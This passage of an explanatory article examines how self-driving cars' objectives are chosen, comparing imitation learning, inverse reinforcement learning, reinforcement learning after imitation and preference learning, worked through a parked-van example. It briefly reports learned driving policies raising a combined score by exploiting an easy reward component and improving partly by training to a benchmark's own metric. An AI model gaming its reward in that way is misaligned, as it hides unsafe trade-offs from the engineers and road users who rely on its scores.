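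| Altruistic | 46.4–51.2 m | 3.61–3.96 m |

The collective planner also drove differently depending on how well others could predict the car. In one merge, it took a narrow gap when others' uncertainty about the car was low, and waited for a wider gap behind the next vehicle when it was higher. Tolksdorf and colleagues set this uncertainty by hand because suitable models are still at an early stage, but a real car would have to estimate it. The other vehicles followed fixed paths, and the reported reductions are in the planner's own measure of risk, not in injuries. The designer must still choose how much weight to give risk relative to travel efficiency, so the collective cost still needs a number like C.

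### Who decides

The companies that design the cars currently make most of these choices. Censi and colleagues, who worked for one such company, argue that engineers should not decide the priorities for safety and liability. They want national or global regulations to set those priorities after public debate and leave the remaining choices to manufacturers. Geisslinger and colleagues also want society to agree on the weights and the maximum acceptable risk. Agreement may be hard to reach. Wongpiromsarn cites survey data in which people disagreed about the best way to drive.

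The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027. This general standard uses a familiar idea from British traffic law, but it does not set a value for C or a speed for passing a parked van. It also compares levels of safety, so a car could meet it on average while exposing pedestrians to more risk, and passengers to less, than a careful driver would.

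Some makers leave part of the choice to the person in the car. Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a human must supervise, has several speed profiles. In October 2025 the company added one called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the Hurry profile. Geisslinger and colleagues see user choice as a way to respect differences between people, but they also cite research showing that passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them whatever the harm to others. A person who selects a faster profile saves time, but people outside the car bear part of the extra risk.

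A rulebook could limit this choice by letting users rank comfort against travel time while regulators control the higher-priority rules about harm. The thresholds would then matter more. In the van example, a user in a hurry could make the car pass at 12 m/s if the collision threshold were 1, but not if it were 0.5.

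## Learning the objective from human driving

Designers who cannot decide on the weights in a reward function can use recordings of people driving instead. Drivers balance delay, comfort, danger and the law without writing down how they weigh them. Imitation learning trains a policy on these recordings without giving it a reward function, and it is Jamgochian's main way of handling uncertainty about the objective.

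Engineers use the recordings in three main ways. Behaviour cloning copies the driver's action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain the actions. Adversarial imitation trains a policy until a classifier can no longer tell its driving from a person's. Cloning needs only the recordings, while the other two usually also need a simulator in which the car can try actions that no human took.

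### Copying what drivers do

Behaviour cloning treats every recorded moment as a situation s paired with the correct action a. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

θ* = arg max Π π_θ(a | s)

The product runs over all the recorded pairs. Suppose 70 of 100 recorded drivers slow to 9 m/s at the parked van and 30 pass at 12 m/s. If the network gives slowing a probability of x, the likelihood of the recordings is x⁷⁰(1 − x)³⁰, which is largest at x = 0.7. This calculation does not include pedestrians, and the cloned car reproduces the mixture of careful and careless drivers, passing at 12 m/s three times in ten.

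If the network output a single average speed, the car would pass at 9.9 m/s. None of the drivers chose that speed, and it is too fast for the car to stop within 12 metres.

### Why small errors grow

A heading error of one degree moves a car travelling at 12 m/s sideways by about 0.2 metres every second, or about a metre in five seconds. Human drivers correct such errors early, so the recordings contain few examples of a car that is a metre off course and pointing at the kerb. The network has to extrapolate, so its next error is likely to be larger. The car's own driving therefore causes a distribution shift, as each error takes it further from anything in the recordings.

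For example, suppose a cloned policy makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong in familiar situations. If the car always recovered at once, it would average 0.06 errors in a one-minute drive. If it never recovered, and every decision after the first error was also wrong, it would average about 18. In a two-minute drive without recovery, it would average about 69, nearly four times as many, because a longer drive gives the car more chances to make the first error and more time to make others afterwards.

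The same thing can happen at the van. If careful drivers slow down well before the blind spot, the recordings rarely show a driver arriving there too fast. A car trained to copy them that starts to slow a second late has few or no examples of what to do next.

More training on the same recordings may not help. *Lao Siji* (2026) compares several ways of training the driving software openpilot, which it adapts to reconstructed street scenes. Longer training on recordings gave the smallest displacement error in its group but added the most failures that were the car's fault. When the car is somewhere the human never went, the recording is a poor guide because it shows a different position and moment in the traffic.

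Engineers can instead collect the missing examples. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods based on an approach called DAgger. The network drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches, and the network trains on those actions. Jamgochian notes that asking human experts is slow and expensive. The expert can also be a planning program or a larger model, but the car then learns that expert's objective instead of a person's.

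### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

A cloned policy can also check whether a situation differs from its training data. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) train an ensemble of networks to imitate expert drivers. Each network scores a plan by the log probability that an expert would drive it. High variance in a plan's scores across the networks is a sign that the situation is unfamiliar, much like disagreement between the truck-driving networks of Hoel and colleagues.

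The car still has to choose a plan, and Filos and colleagues test two rules for combining the scores. One averages them across the networks. The other judges each plan by its lowest score and picks the plan for which this is highest. Both also favour plans that end near the car's destination. In the following made-up example, the two plans are equally good in that respect:

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
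|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve around an obstacle | −1 | −1 | −9 | −3.7 | −9 |
| Stop | −4 | −5 | −4 | −4.3 | −5 |

The averaging rule selects the swerve, which two networks rate as very human. The worst-case rule selects stopping, because one network rates the swerve as extremely unlikely. The variance is about 14 for the swerve and 0.2 for stopping.

On recordings from Boston, the worst-case rule's plans averaged 3.29 metres from the path the human took, compared with 3.64 metres for an earlier method that uses one network. Filos and colleagues also built a set of unfamiliar simulated driving tasks and report that their methods outperformed the earlier ones on these tasks.

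If the networks disagree too much for any plan to be safe, a version called AdaRIP queries a human expert about what to do and learns from the answer while driving. This requires an expert who can answer in time. The method also detects only unfamiliar scenes, so it misses bad habits that most of the recorded drivers share.

### Inferring the weights

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) aims to recover the objective behind drivers' actions, so that a planner can use it in situations the drivers never met. Jamgochian describes an early method by Abbeel and Ng in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as travel time or distance from other cars. Many different sets of weights can explain the same driving, so later methods add a rule for choosing among them.

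Maximum-entropy IRL applies the noisy-rationality formula to whole trajectories. With travel time and collision risk as the two features, the probability of a trajectory τ is

P(τ) = exp(−w_t × time(τ) − w_r × risk(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same expression over all possible trajectories. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Of all the distributions that match the drivers' average time and risk, this one has the highest entropy, so it assumes no preferences beyond those needed for the match. The algorithm finds the weights as follows:

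1. Start with a guess for both weights.
2. Calculate the average time and risk of the trajectories that the formula predicts.
3. Compare them with the averages in the recordings. If the predicted trajectories are riskier than the recorded ones, raise w_r, and if they are slower, raise w_t. In the opposite cases, lower them.
4. Repeat until the averages match.

Suppose 80 of 100 drivers slow to 9 m/s at the van and the others pass at 12 m/s, where the collision risk is 0.01. The recorded averages are 6.33 seconds and a risk of 0.002. The formula matches both if it gives slowing a probability of 0.8, which requires

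0.01 × w_r − 1.67 × w_t = ln 4, or about 1.39

This is one equation with two unknowns, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit the recordings perfectly. The penalty for a collision, measured in seconds, is C = w_r / w_t.

| w_t, per second | w_r, per collision | Implied C | Predicted share who slow down if p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 155 | 1,550 s | 46% |
| 1 | 305 | 305 s | 16% |
| 10 | 1,805 | 181 s | almost none |
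| −0.83 | 0.005 | none, because delay is a benefit | 80% |

The last row shows the weights the algorithm reaches if it starts with both at zero and changes each in proportion to its mismatch. The initial mismatch is 0.5 for time and only 0.003 for risk, so nearly all the adjustment goes to the time weight. The resulting weights reward delay and barely penalize collisions. The formula predicts the same driving at this van for all four rows, but very different driving on a street with no pedestrians, where a planner using the last row would drive slowly for no reason.

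Recordings from a different street could help, though more from the same van would not. If half the drivers slow down where p is 0.005, the two weights must balance there, so C is about 333 seconds. The recordings from the first street then give a w_r of about 277 and a w_t of about 0.83. This works only if the drivers know p on both streets.

Some ambiguity about the reward remains however many streets the researchers record. For example, two reward functions predict the same driving if they differ only by reward shaping that adds the same total to every trip from a given starting point. If the researchers assume that drivers always choose perfectly, a reward of zero everywhere also fits any recording, because it makes every action equally good.

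### Training against a classifier

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) does not need a list of features. It trains two networks in turn:

1. The policy drives in a simulator, which produces new pairs of situations and actions.
2. A classifier learns to estimate D, the probability that a given pair came from a human recording and not from the policy.
3. The policy receives more reward for pairs with a higher D, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more.
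4. The two networks repeat these steps until the classifier can do no better than guess.

The best possible classifier sets D to h/(h + m), where h is how often the pair occurs in human driving and m is how often it occurs in the policy's driving. Suppose people pass the van at 12 m/s in 2% of cases and the policy does so in 8%, with all other passes at 9 m/s. D is then 2/(2 + 8), or 0.2, for passing at 12 m/s and 98/(98 + 92), or about 0.52, for passing at 9 m/s. A common reward, −ln(1 − D), gives the policy 0.22 for passing at 12 m/s and 0.73 for passing at 9 m/s, so it learns to slow down more often.

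GAIL reduces compounding errors because training includes the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. If the policy drifts a metre off course, the classifier easily classifies the situation as one that people avoid, so the policy receives little reward until it returns. This benefit depends on how well the simulator represents real traffic.

Designers cannot use the classifier to learn what drivers value or to infer a value of C, because when training succeeds, D is 0.5 everywhere and every action gets the same reward. Matching frequencies also does little to prevent rare disasters, since a policy that crashes once in 10,000 trips drives almost exactly like one that never crashes. Jamgochian, Buehrle and colleagues (2022) point out in *SHAIL* that earlier researchers had mostly tested adversarial imitation on highways, and their simulated cars still had collisions.

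### SHAIL: imitation with a safety check

Safety-Aware Hierarchical Adversarial Imitation Learning (SHAIL) chooses among whole manoeuvres, called options, as the planner COBeTS does. In the experiments, each option has a target speed and a time at which to reach it, and a simple controller applies the constant acceleration needed.

Recordings of human driving do not show which manoeuvre the driver had in mind. SHAIL does not need this information because its classifier compares only the situation and acceleration at each moment. The selector, the network that picks an option, receives the sum of the classifier's rewards over the time that option ran, with later rewards discounted.

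A separate check predicts whether each option is safe. The probability of choosing option o in situation s is

P(o | s) ∝ p_safe(s, o) × ψ(o | s)

where ψ is the learned selector's preference and p_safe is the predicted probability that the option is safe. In the experiments, p_safe is either 0 or 1. The check rules out an option if the car would hit another vehicle, assuming that the other vehicles keep their present velocity. One option, HardBrake, is always allowed, so the car never runs out of choices.

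Suppose the selector gives speeding up a probability of 0.6, holding speed 0.3 and HardBrake 0.1. If the check rules out speeding up, the remaining probabilities are rescaled to 0.75 for holding speed and 0.25 for HardBrake. If holding speed is unsafe too, the car brakes. The check also runs while an option is in progress and returns control to the selector if the option becomes unsafe.

Jamgochian and colleagues built a simulator from the Interaction dataset, a collection of recorded urban traffic. They used five recordings of one American roundabout, with more than 750 vehicle tracks. The simulated car followed the path of a recorded vehicle, and the policy controlled only its acceleration. The policy's inputs were the car's speed, how fast it was turning, and the relative position and velocity of the nearest vehicle in each of five directions.

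The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so they could have driven into a car that was behaving correctly. To prevent this during testing, the simulator switched any vehicle about to cause such a collision to a standard car-following rule, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The researchers also tested IDM as a way to drive the car itself. In one experiment, they trained and tested each policy on the same recording. In the other, they trained on four recordings and tested on the fifth.

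| Policy | Same recording: runs without a collision | Average distance | Held-out recording: runs without a collision | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 45.3% | 49.8 m | 40.4% | 48.8 m |
| SHAIL without the safety check | 53.0% | 54.5 m | 39.9% | 46.3 m |
| IDM | 66.2% | 67.5 m | 56.3% | 59.9 m |
| GAIL | 68.3% | 65.3 m | 51.6% | 54.5 m |
| SHAIL | 77.7% | 70.6 m | 64.4% | 61.6 m |
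| Recorded drivers | 100% | 82.1 m | 100% | 81.9 m |

SHAIL did best among the automated policies in both experiments, and the safety check explains much of the difference. Removing both the check and the ability to end an option early lowered SHAIL's performance by about 25 percentage points in each experiment, making it worse than GAIL. The experiments did not test the two parts separately. On the held-out recording, IDM, which involves no learning, also avoided collisions more often than GAIL or cloning.

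On the held-out recording, GAIL drove more like a person than SHAIL did, but its cars collided more often. After ten seconds, their typical error relative to the human's position was 14.7 metres, compared with 18.1 metres for SHAIL's cars. GAIL's accelerations were also much closer to those of human drivers. Jamgochian and colleagues attribute SHAIL's jerky driving to its simple constant-acceleration options.

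SHAIL still collided in more than a third of held-out runs, far too many for a real road. The researchers write that the safety layer can guarantee that the car takes only safe and feasible actions, but this holds only if the layer's check can predict danger. A check that assumes constant velocity can't predict that a driver is about to accelerate into the roundabout. It would also allow the car to pass the parked van at 12 m/s, because it considers only vehicles and not a hidden pedestrian. Braking hard may be dangerous too. The held-out test used new traffic at the same roundabout, so it shows little about how SHAIL would drive elsewhere.

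*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) also combines learned driving with an explicit check. It adds a layer that adjusts the output of an existing learned planner and includes a geometric feasibility test. On 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97. The car also drove further, so collisions per kilometre fell proportionally more, from 8.19 to 5.62. On a subset of 36 routes, removing the feasibility test increased collisions from 10 to 17, with almost no change in the distance driven.

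### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Many recent systems use one large network to convert camera images into a planned path. Some are vision-language-action models, which build on networks trained on images and text. Developers usually train these systems by imitation first and then refine them in a stage that Yang and colleagues call post-training. This stage can include copying a stronger model, learning from comparisons between trajectories, or choosing the best of several outputs while driving. The most developed approach is reinforcement learning, which again requires a reward function.

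To stop the car from forgetting what it learned from people, developers often penalise changes from the imitation policy. The training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from those of the imitation policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single choice, the best new policy multiplies each action's old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

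Suppose the imitation policy passes the van at 12 m/s in 30% of encounters, the reward is the negative of the expected cost in seconds, and β is 1. With C = 1,000, further training reduces that share to about 0.01%. With C = 100, the share rises to 45%, and lowering β to 0.1 as well raises it to 99.7%. Designers who used imitation to avoid choosing C therefore still have to choose it, and a poor choice can make the car less careful than the people it learned from. If the imitation policy never slowed down, the share would stay at 100% for any C, because training multiplies the policy's existing probability of slowing down, which would be zero.

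Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, measured the effect of reinforcement learning on a vision-language-action model. They first trained it on about 3.1 million samples of expert driving. They then froze that model and trained a small network to make limited corrections to its planned path and speed, using 100 million samples from 64 copies of the CARLA driving simulator. The reward at each step was

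progress along the route × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − P

Each factor p, between 0 and 1, reduces the credit for progress when the car breaks a softer rule. The penalty P applies to serious events, such as a collision or running a red light, which also end the run.

One test, CARLA longest6 v2, has 36 routes of 1 to 2 km, each with fast traffic and several dangerous situations. After imitation alone, the model succeeded on none and covered 21% of the distance on average. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded on nine routes (25%) and covered 47% of the distance. Its driving score, which is out of 100, rose from 18.4 to 39.9. This improvement required extensive training. With 10 million samples and smaller batches, the score was 12.7, lower than after imitation alone.

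Bench2Drive, another CARLA test, has 220 short routes with one dangerous situation on each. Shi and colleagues compare an imitation-only driver, SimLingo, with a version of CLEAR built on the same kind of language model:

| Bench2Drive measure | SimLingo, imitation only | CLEAR, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 67.3% | 68.2% |
| Giving way | 53.3% | 69.0% |
| Overtaking | 57.0% | 66.0% |
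| Emergency braking | 88.3% | 83.4% |
| Traffic signs | 82.5% | 67.9% |
| Comfort score | 33.7 | 31.1 |

The car became better at giving way and overtaking but worse at obeying signs and braking in an emergency. The overall success rate hardly changed, so it does not reveal this trade-off on its own. The reward was designed so that maximizing it also maximizes the benchmark's own metric, so the improvement on the longer routes partly reflects training for that metric. Shi and colleagues did all the training in simulation and leave the transfer to real cars to future work.

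Yang and colleagues found that researchers usually set reward weights by hand and that a car can raise its combined score by exploiting an easy component. The best driver in their table of refined drivers succeeded on 73.7% of Bench2Drive routes. On NAVSIM, a popular test based on recorded scenes, scores are so close that small differences are hard to interpret. Real-vehicle tests are rare and use different cars, sensors and measures.

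Omissions from the written objective matter here too. *AXE* (2026), a report on an entry in a simulated driving challenge, uses imitation followed by reinforcement learning, with β = 0.02. Its planner accounts for collisions, the drivable area, progress and similarity to human driving, but not comfort. Its training labels also omit the state of traffic lights, so the car can run a red light.

### Does human driving show what people want?

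The case for imitating human drivers is strongest in ordinary traffic, where people rarely crash and routinely handle situations that nobody has put into a formula. A car that imitates them also behaves as other drivers expect.

The case is weaker where people commonly break the rules, as with speeding. Suppose the speed limit past the van is 9 m/s, and 80 of 100 drivers pass at 12 m/s. A car that cloned their driving would speed in 80% of its encounters. With w_t = 1, maximum-entropy IRL would set C at 28 seconds, as if drivers would rather injure someone than lose half a minute. Other explanations are far more plausible. The drivers may not have thought about a hidden pedestrian, or they may be following the car in front. If they believe p is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the same driving implies a C of 2,800 seconds.

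Drivers' choices also leave out the preferences of people outside the car, such as pedestrians, cyclists and residents. Even a perfect inference from driving records would therefore recover only what drivers want, which may differ from what people want when everyone is included.

Developers could train only on data from careful drivers, but they would first have to define careful driving, and that definition would specify much of the objective. For example, a rule that excludes anyone who breaks the speed limit would also exclude a driver who briefly speeds up to get out of another vehicle's way.

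Deliberate corrections are imperfect evidence as well. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, studied 11,162 times a person took control from an automated car in Chinese cities. Drivers sometimes intervened when the car's plan was reasonable, and sometimes later than they should have. More than a third of the original takeover records concerned navigation, such as a missed turn, so a takeover does not always mean the driver saw danger.

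To correct for late reactions, the researchers generated versions of each human correction that began earlier, in half-second steps, along with variations on the car's own plans. They trained a second network to score these alternatives, using human driving and the fact that a takeover had followed the recorded path. In the six seconds before a takeover, the best alternative replaced the recorded path as the training example if it scored sufficiently higher than that path.

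In simulations reconstructed from real scenes, the original car succeeded in 70.87% of runs. Training it to directly copy the takeover recordings raised the success rate to 75.30%, and training it on the corrected examples instead raised it to 81.60%.

The parked van example shows the benefit and a possible weakness of moving corrections earlier. A driver at 12 m/s who starts to react 12 metres from a pedestrian will hit them, because the car needs 18 metres to stop. The same response half a second earlier would start 18 metres away and stop the car just in time. But if the pedestrian was still hidden at that moment, the car can learn the earlier response only as general caution near parked vans.

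Crashes are so rare in driving data that a network may not learn what leads to one. Suppose the true probability p of a collision when driving fast past a certain kind of van is 1 in 100,000, and the recordings contain 10,000 fast passes. There is a 90% chance that none of them ends in a collision, in which case passing fast would look harmless. Human safety drivers make crashes even rarer in the data, because they usually step in before a dangerous situation becomes a crash.

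*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests for this problem in world models, networks that generate video of what may happen next. The researchers gave two existing models dashcam footage from shortly before real crashes. Both often generated a future with no collision, which could make a dangerous plan look as safe as a cautious one. The researchers then trained their own model on roughly equal amounts of routine driving and clips from accident videos. They report that it predicted imminent collisions better and still raised few false alarms.

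A model can learn from accident videos what leads to a crash, but not how much delay people would accept to avoid one. The researchers therefore had to write the formula for choosing between plans, including its weights, themselves. It multiplies a penalty factor for predicted collisions by a weighted average of safety margin, progress and comfort.

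## Learning the objective from human judgements

Developers can show people several possible manoeuvres and ask which is best, instead of recording how they drive. People can judge manoeuvres they have never performed, including responses to rare dangers, and the judges can include pedestrians and cyclists as well as drivers. Their answers also show which options they reject, information that a recording of a single drive leaves out.

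### From a choice to a weight

Researchers usually describe such answers with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If trajectories A and B have rewards R(A) and R(B), a person prefers A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the noisy-rationality formula for two options. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

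For example, a rater compares passing the parked van at 9 m/s and at 12 m/s, and knows that p is 0.01. If the reward is the negative of the expected cost in seconds, the reward for 9 m/s is higher by 0.01C − 1.67. Suppose the designers consider C = 100 and C = 1,000 equally likely. A rater with C = 100 would choose 9 m/s with probability 0.34, and one with C = 1,000 would almost always choose it. If the rater chooses 9 m/s, Bayes' rule raises the probability of C = 1,000 from 0.5 to 0.75. If the rater chooses 12 m/s, that probability falls to about 0.0004, so a single careless answer can nearly rule out C = 1,000 even if that is the rater's true value.

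In practice, the reward has many weights or is the output of a neural network, and developers adjust it to make all the recorded answers as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so if a rater picks the less dangerous of two dangerous manoeuvres, the answer doesn't show that both are unacceptable.

The answers can also confuse p with C, as driving records do, because a rater watching a video has to guess p.

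### Choosing the next question

Some comparisons reveal much more about C than others. The table shows how useful one answer is when C is equally likely to be 100 or 1,000 and the designers tell the rater the value of p.

| Stated p | Chooses 9 m/s if C = 100 | Chooses 9 m/s if C = 1,000 | Chance of identifying C from one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 100% | 83% |
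| 0.005 | 24% | 97% | 86% |
| 0.0001 | 16% | 17% | 51% |

When p is 0.1, slowing down is clearly better for both values of C, so a rater's answer doesn't help determine which value the rater holds. When p is 0.0001, raters with either value usually prefer to keep going. Questions with p between these extremes are useful where the two values of C predict different answers.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues automated this choice in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). Their program designed pairs of driving trajectories so that whichever one a person preferred, the answer would rule out as many of the remaining plausible weights as possible.

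### Direct preference optimisation

Developers can also adjust the driving policy directly, without first training a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from research on language models, starts from a policy trained by imitation, π_ref. As in reinforcement learning after imitation, where β sets the penalty for changes, the best new policy π is proportional to π_ref × exp(reward/β). Solving for the reward gives

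reward = β log(π / π_ref) + constant

The constant is the same for every trajectory in a scene, so it cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. For a preferred trajectory w and a rejected trajectory l, training then minimises

−log σ(β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This raises the probability of w relative to l, compared with the imitation policy.

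Suppose the imitation policy slows for the van in 70% of encounters, and 80 of 100 raters prefer slowing. With β = 1, minimizing the loss multiplies the odds of slowing by four, so the car slows in about 90% of encounters. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the car almost never passes at 12 m/s, even though 20 raters preferred that speed. If the raters split evenly, the policy doesn't change, and the car still passes at 12 m/s in 30% of encounters.

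With DPO, the designers do not have to choose C, but the objective is harder to inspect. An engineer can calculate the reward difference that the new policy implies between two trajectories, but this single number does not separate delay from harm.

### Waymo's rated trajectories

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe a public Waymo dataset built around rare situations, such as a falling scooter or a flock of birds on the road. It has 4,021 recorded segments from eight cameras. Trained raters judged possible responses as follows:

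1. They found the earliest moment at which the critical event was visible and the car had started to react.
2. A prediction model generated up to 64 trajectories, and software reduced them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12.
3. The raters chose three of these, including at least one good response, to cover the next 5 seconds.
4. Each trajectory started with 10 points. The raters deducted 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They could deduct more when several faults occurred together.

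The raters could also see how other road users in the recording later moved, which could bias their ratings when a danger is hidden. If nobody emerges from behind the van, slowing down may look like unnecessary braking and lose a point. Suppose passing at 12 m/s loses all 10 points if a pedestrian steps out. A car that maximised its average rating would then slow down only if 10p exceeded 1 − p, or p was above about 9%. At p = 0.01 it would drive past at 12 m/s. Raters can avoid this by judging the risk as it appeared at the time, but Xu and colleagues do not specify whether they should.

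### The Rater Feedback Score

A planner will rarely produce exactly one of the three rated trajectories. The Rater Feedback Score therefore compares its position with each of them after 3 and 5 seconds. The planner gets a trajectory's full rating if it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways at 3 seconds, or 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. These tolerances shrink at speeds below 11 m/s, to half their size at walking pace. Outside them, the score is

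rating × 0.1^(e − 1)

where e is the larger of the two errors, each divided by its tolerance. The planner gets the best score across the three trajectories at each time, the two results are averaged, and any final score below 4 becomes 4.

Suppose the car approaches the van at 12 m/s, the raters give 10 points for slowing to 9 m/s, and the other two rated trajectories are far away. If speed changes are instant, planners that choose different speeds get these scores:

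| Speed past the van | Distance ahead of the rated trajectory at 3 s and 5 s | Score | If a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s | 0 m, 0 m | 10 | stops in time |
| 10 m/s | 3 m, 5 m | 10 | impact at 4.0 m/s |
| 10.5 m/s | 4.5 m, 7.5 m | 8.3 | impact at 5.4 m/s |
| 11 m/s | 6 m, 10 m | 4 | impact at 6.6 m/s |
| 12 m/s | 9 m, 15 m | 4 | impact at 8.5 m/s |

The tolerance allows for several good ways to drive, but here a speed at which the car would hit the pedestrian also gets full marks. Because the minimum score is 4, some bad plans can score the same even though some are worse than others. In one published example, all three rated trajectories turn left and the planner turns right, which scores 4. A good manoeuvre that no rater considered would also score 4.

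The Rater Feedback Score measures something that displacement error misses. Among 19 entries to Waymo's public challenge, the two were only mildly correlated. One entry had one of the lowest average displacement errors, at 2.8 metres, but a lower score than most.

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) objects that human ratings are expensive and that the difference between a 7 and an 8 is unclear without public criteria. Waymo's paper, published the same month, lists the deductions, but raters can deduct more at their discretion, so part of the objection still applies.

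### Preference labels without human raters

Methods with "preference" in their name do not always collect human judgements. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds its comparisons from recorded driving and a simulator's rules. It is meant to correct a weakness of imitation, which penalises errors of the same size equally, even when one is more dangerous. In an emergency stop, a plan that ends 2 metres behind the human driver's position has the same error as one that ends 2 metres ahead, although only the second may hit something.

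Their policy chooses among 8,192 standard trajectories. For each scene, they sample 1,024 trajectories from the policy and select two. The preferred trajectory has the best combination of similarity to the recorded human drive and the simulator's score. The rejected one is the trajectory closest to the human drive among those that score below 0.3. The simulator's score is

no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

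with every term between 0 and 1.

In the van example, suppose nobody steps out in the recording and the simulator measures progress against a car travelling at 12 m/s. Passing at 12 m/s then scores 1, and passing at 9 m/s scores about 0.90. Both are far above 0.3, so neither can be the rejected trajectory. The comparisons mostly train the policy to avoid simulated crashes and off-road driving, and contain no information about how much delay people would accept to avoid a small risk.

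On the NAVSIM benchmark, DPO raised the score from 88.8 to 90.0, while the recorded human drivers scored 94.8. The benchmark uses the same formula that supplied the labels, so the increase does not show that people would prefer the new driving. Pairing the best and worst trajectories gave only 89.3, so choosing rejected trajectories that resembled human driving did help. Shang and colleagues also tested the policy on Bench2Drive, where it succeeded on 30.6% of routes, compared with 30.0% for the best earlier planner in their table. They give no Bench2Drive result for their policy without DPO, so DPO's effect there is unknown. They acknowledge that a fixed formula cannot cover every risk.

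In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also take their labels from a simulator's rules and from how close each trajectory is to the human's. They sort trajectories into desirable and undesirable groups instead of pairing them, which lets them use more of the trajectories in each scene.

### Rankings from a vision-language model

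*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human rater with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model. A separate driving model generates 12 trajectories for a scene. Gemini receives recent camera images, the car's speed and route, and an overhead picture of each trajectory. It describes the scene and its hazards step by step, then picks one trajectory. Pairing that trajectory with each of the others gives 11 comparisons for training the driving model by DPO. Gemini does not have to run in the car.

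The researchers tested several kinds of training on Waymo's rated scenes:

| Training after the initial model | Rater Feedback Score | Average displacement error over 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Gemini's rankings only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation, then human preference pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation, then Gemini's rankings | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

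Gemini's rankings gave the highest Rater Feedback Score, but human pairs gave the smallest displacement error. Without imitation, Gemini's rankings made that error worse.

Xu and colleagues suggest that Gemini's comparisons are more varied and informative than the human ones. But their experiment does not show that Gemini judges driving better than people do, because Gemini supplied 11 comparisons per scene and the human ratings supplied only three. The human comparisons also used trajectories from Waymo's dataset, while Gemini's used the driving model's own output. A fairer test would have people choose from the same 12 trajectories as Gemini. Outsiders cannot easily run the comparison themselves, because Waymo has released ratings only for its validation scenes, and Xu and colleagues do not explain where their ratings for training came from.

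A direct check of Gemini's choices found a much smaller benefit. The trajectories Gemini picked from the initial model's output had an average Rater Feedback Score of 7.30, compared with 7.23 for those to which the model assigned the highest probability.

Other evidence suggests general models are poor judges of close decisions. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 862 pairs from the dataset of Song and colleagues. Each pair contains a recorded human drive and an alternative, and the pairs were chosen because standard scoring rules often misjudge such cases. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 agreed with the human label about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A rule that always chose the trajectory closest to the recorded drive agreed 70.5% of the time.

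Models often misjudge positions and distances. In one example, a model trained on human preferences missed a vehicle blocking the road and wrongly treated both trajectories as staying in lane. A planner trained on rankings with such errors would learn to repeat them, and a test that used the same model as the judge would not reveal them.

Sun and colleagues therefore use the language model only to decide which rules apply to a scene, and ordinary software measures how well the trajectory follows them. For example, crossing a double yellow line to get round a stopped truck can be reasonable, so the model may switch off the lane-keeping rule. After training on human labels, the system picked the preferred trajectory in 82.8% of pairs. The researchers tested it only on recorded scenes, without letting its judgements affect a car's driving.

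### When raters disagree

*Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) measured how often three people agreed when judging interventions by an automatic emergency braking system. All three gave the same rating in just over two-thirds of cases. They saw only overhead replays that showed vehicles as boxes, so some of the disagreement may come from missing information. Better video could reduce that part, but not differences in how people weigh caution against delay.

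In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three annotators listed every acceptable response to driving scenes, and they agreed less on road hazards than on other scenes. The paper attributes this to careful lane keeping, swerving and stopping all being defensible at times. The measure was strict, since lists that differed by even one response counted as disagreement.

Researchers often remove such cases. For *DriveCritic*, one author labelled the entire test set of 1,166 pairs and discarded any that seemed too ambiguous. Sun and colleagues then removed another 304, or 26%, because they saw no clear preference. This makes scoring methods easier to compare, but it also excludes the decisions where people's objectives are least certain.

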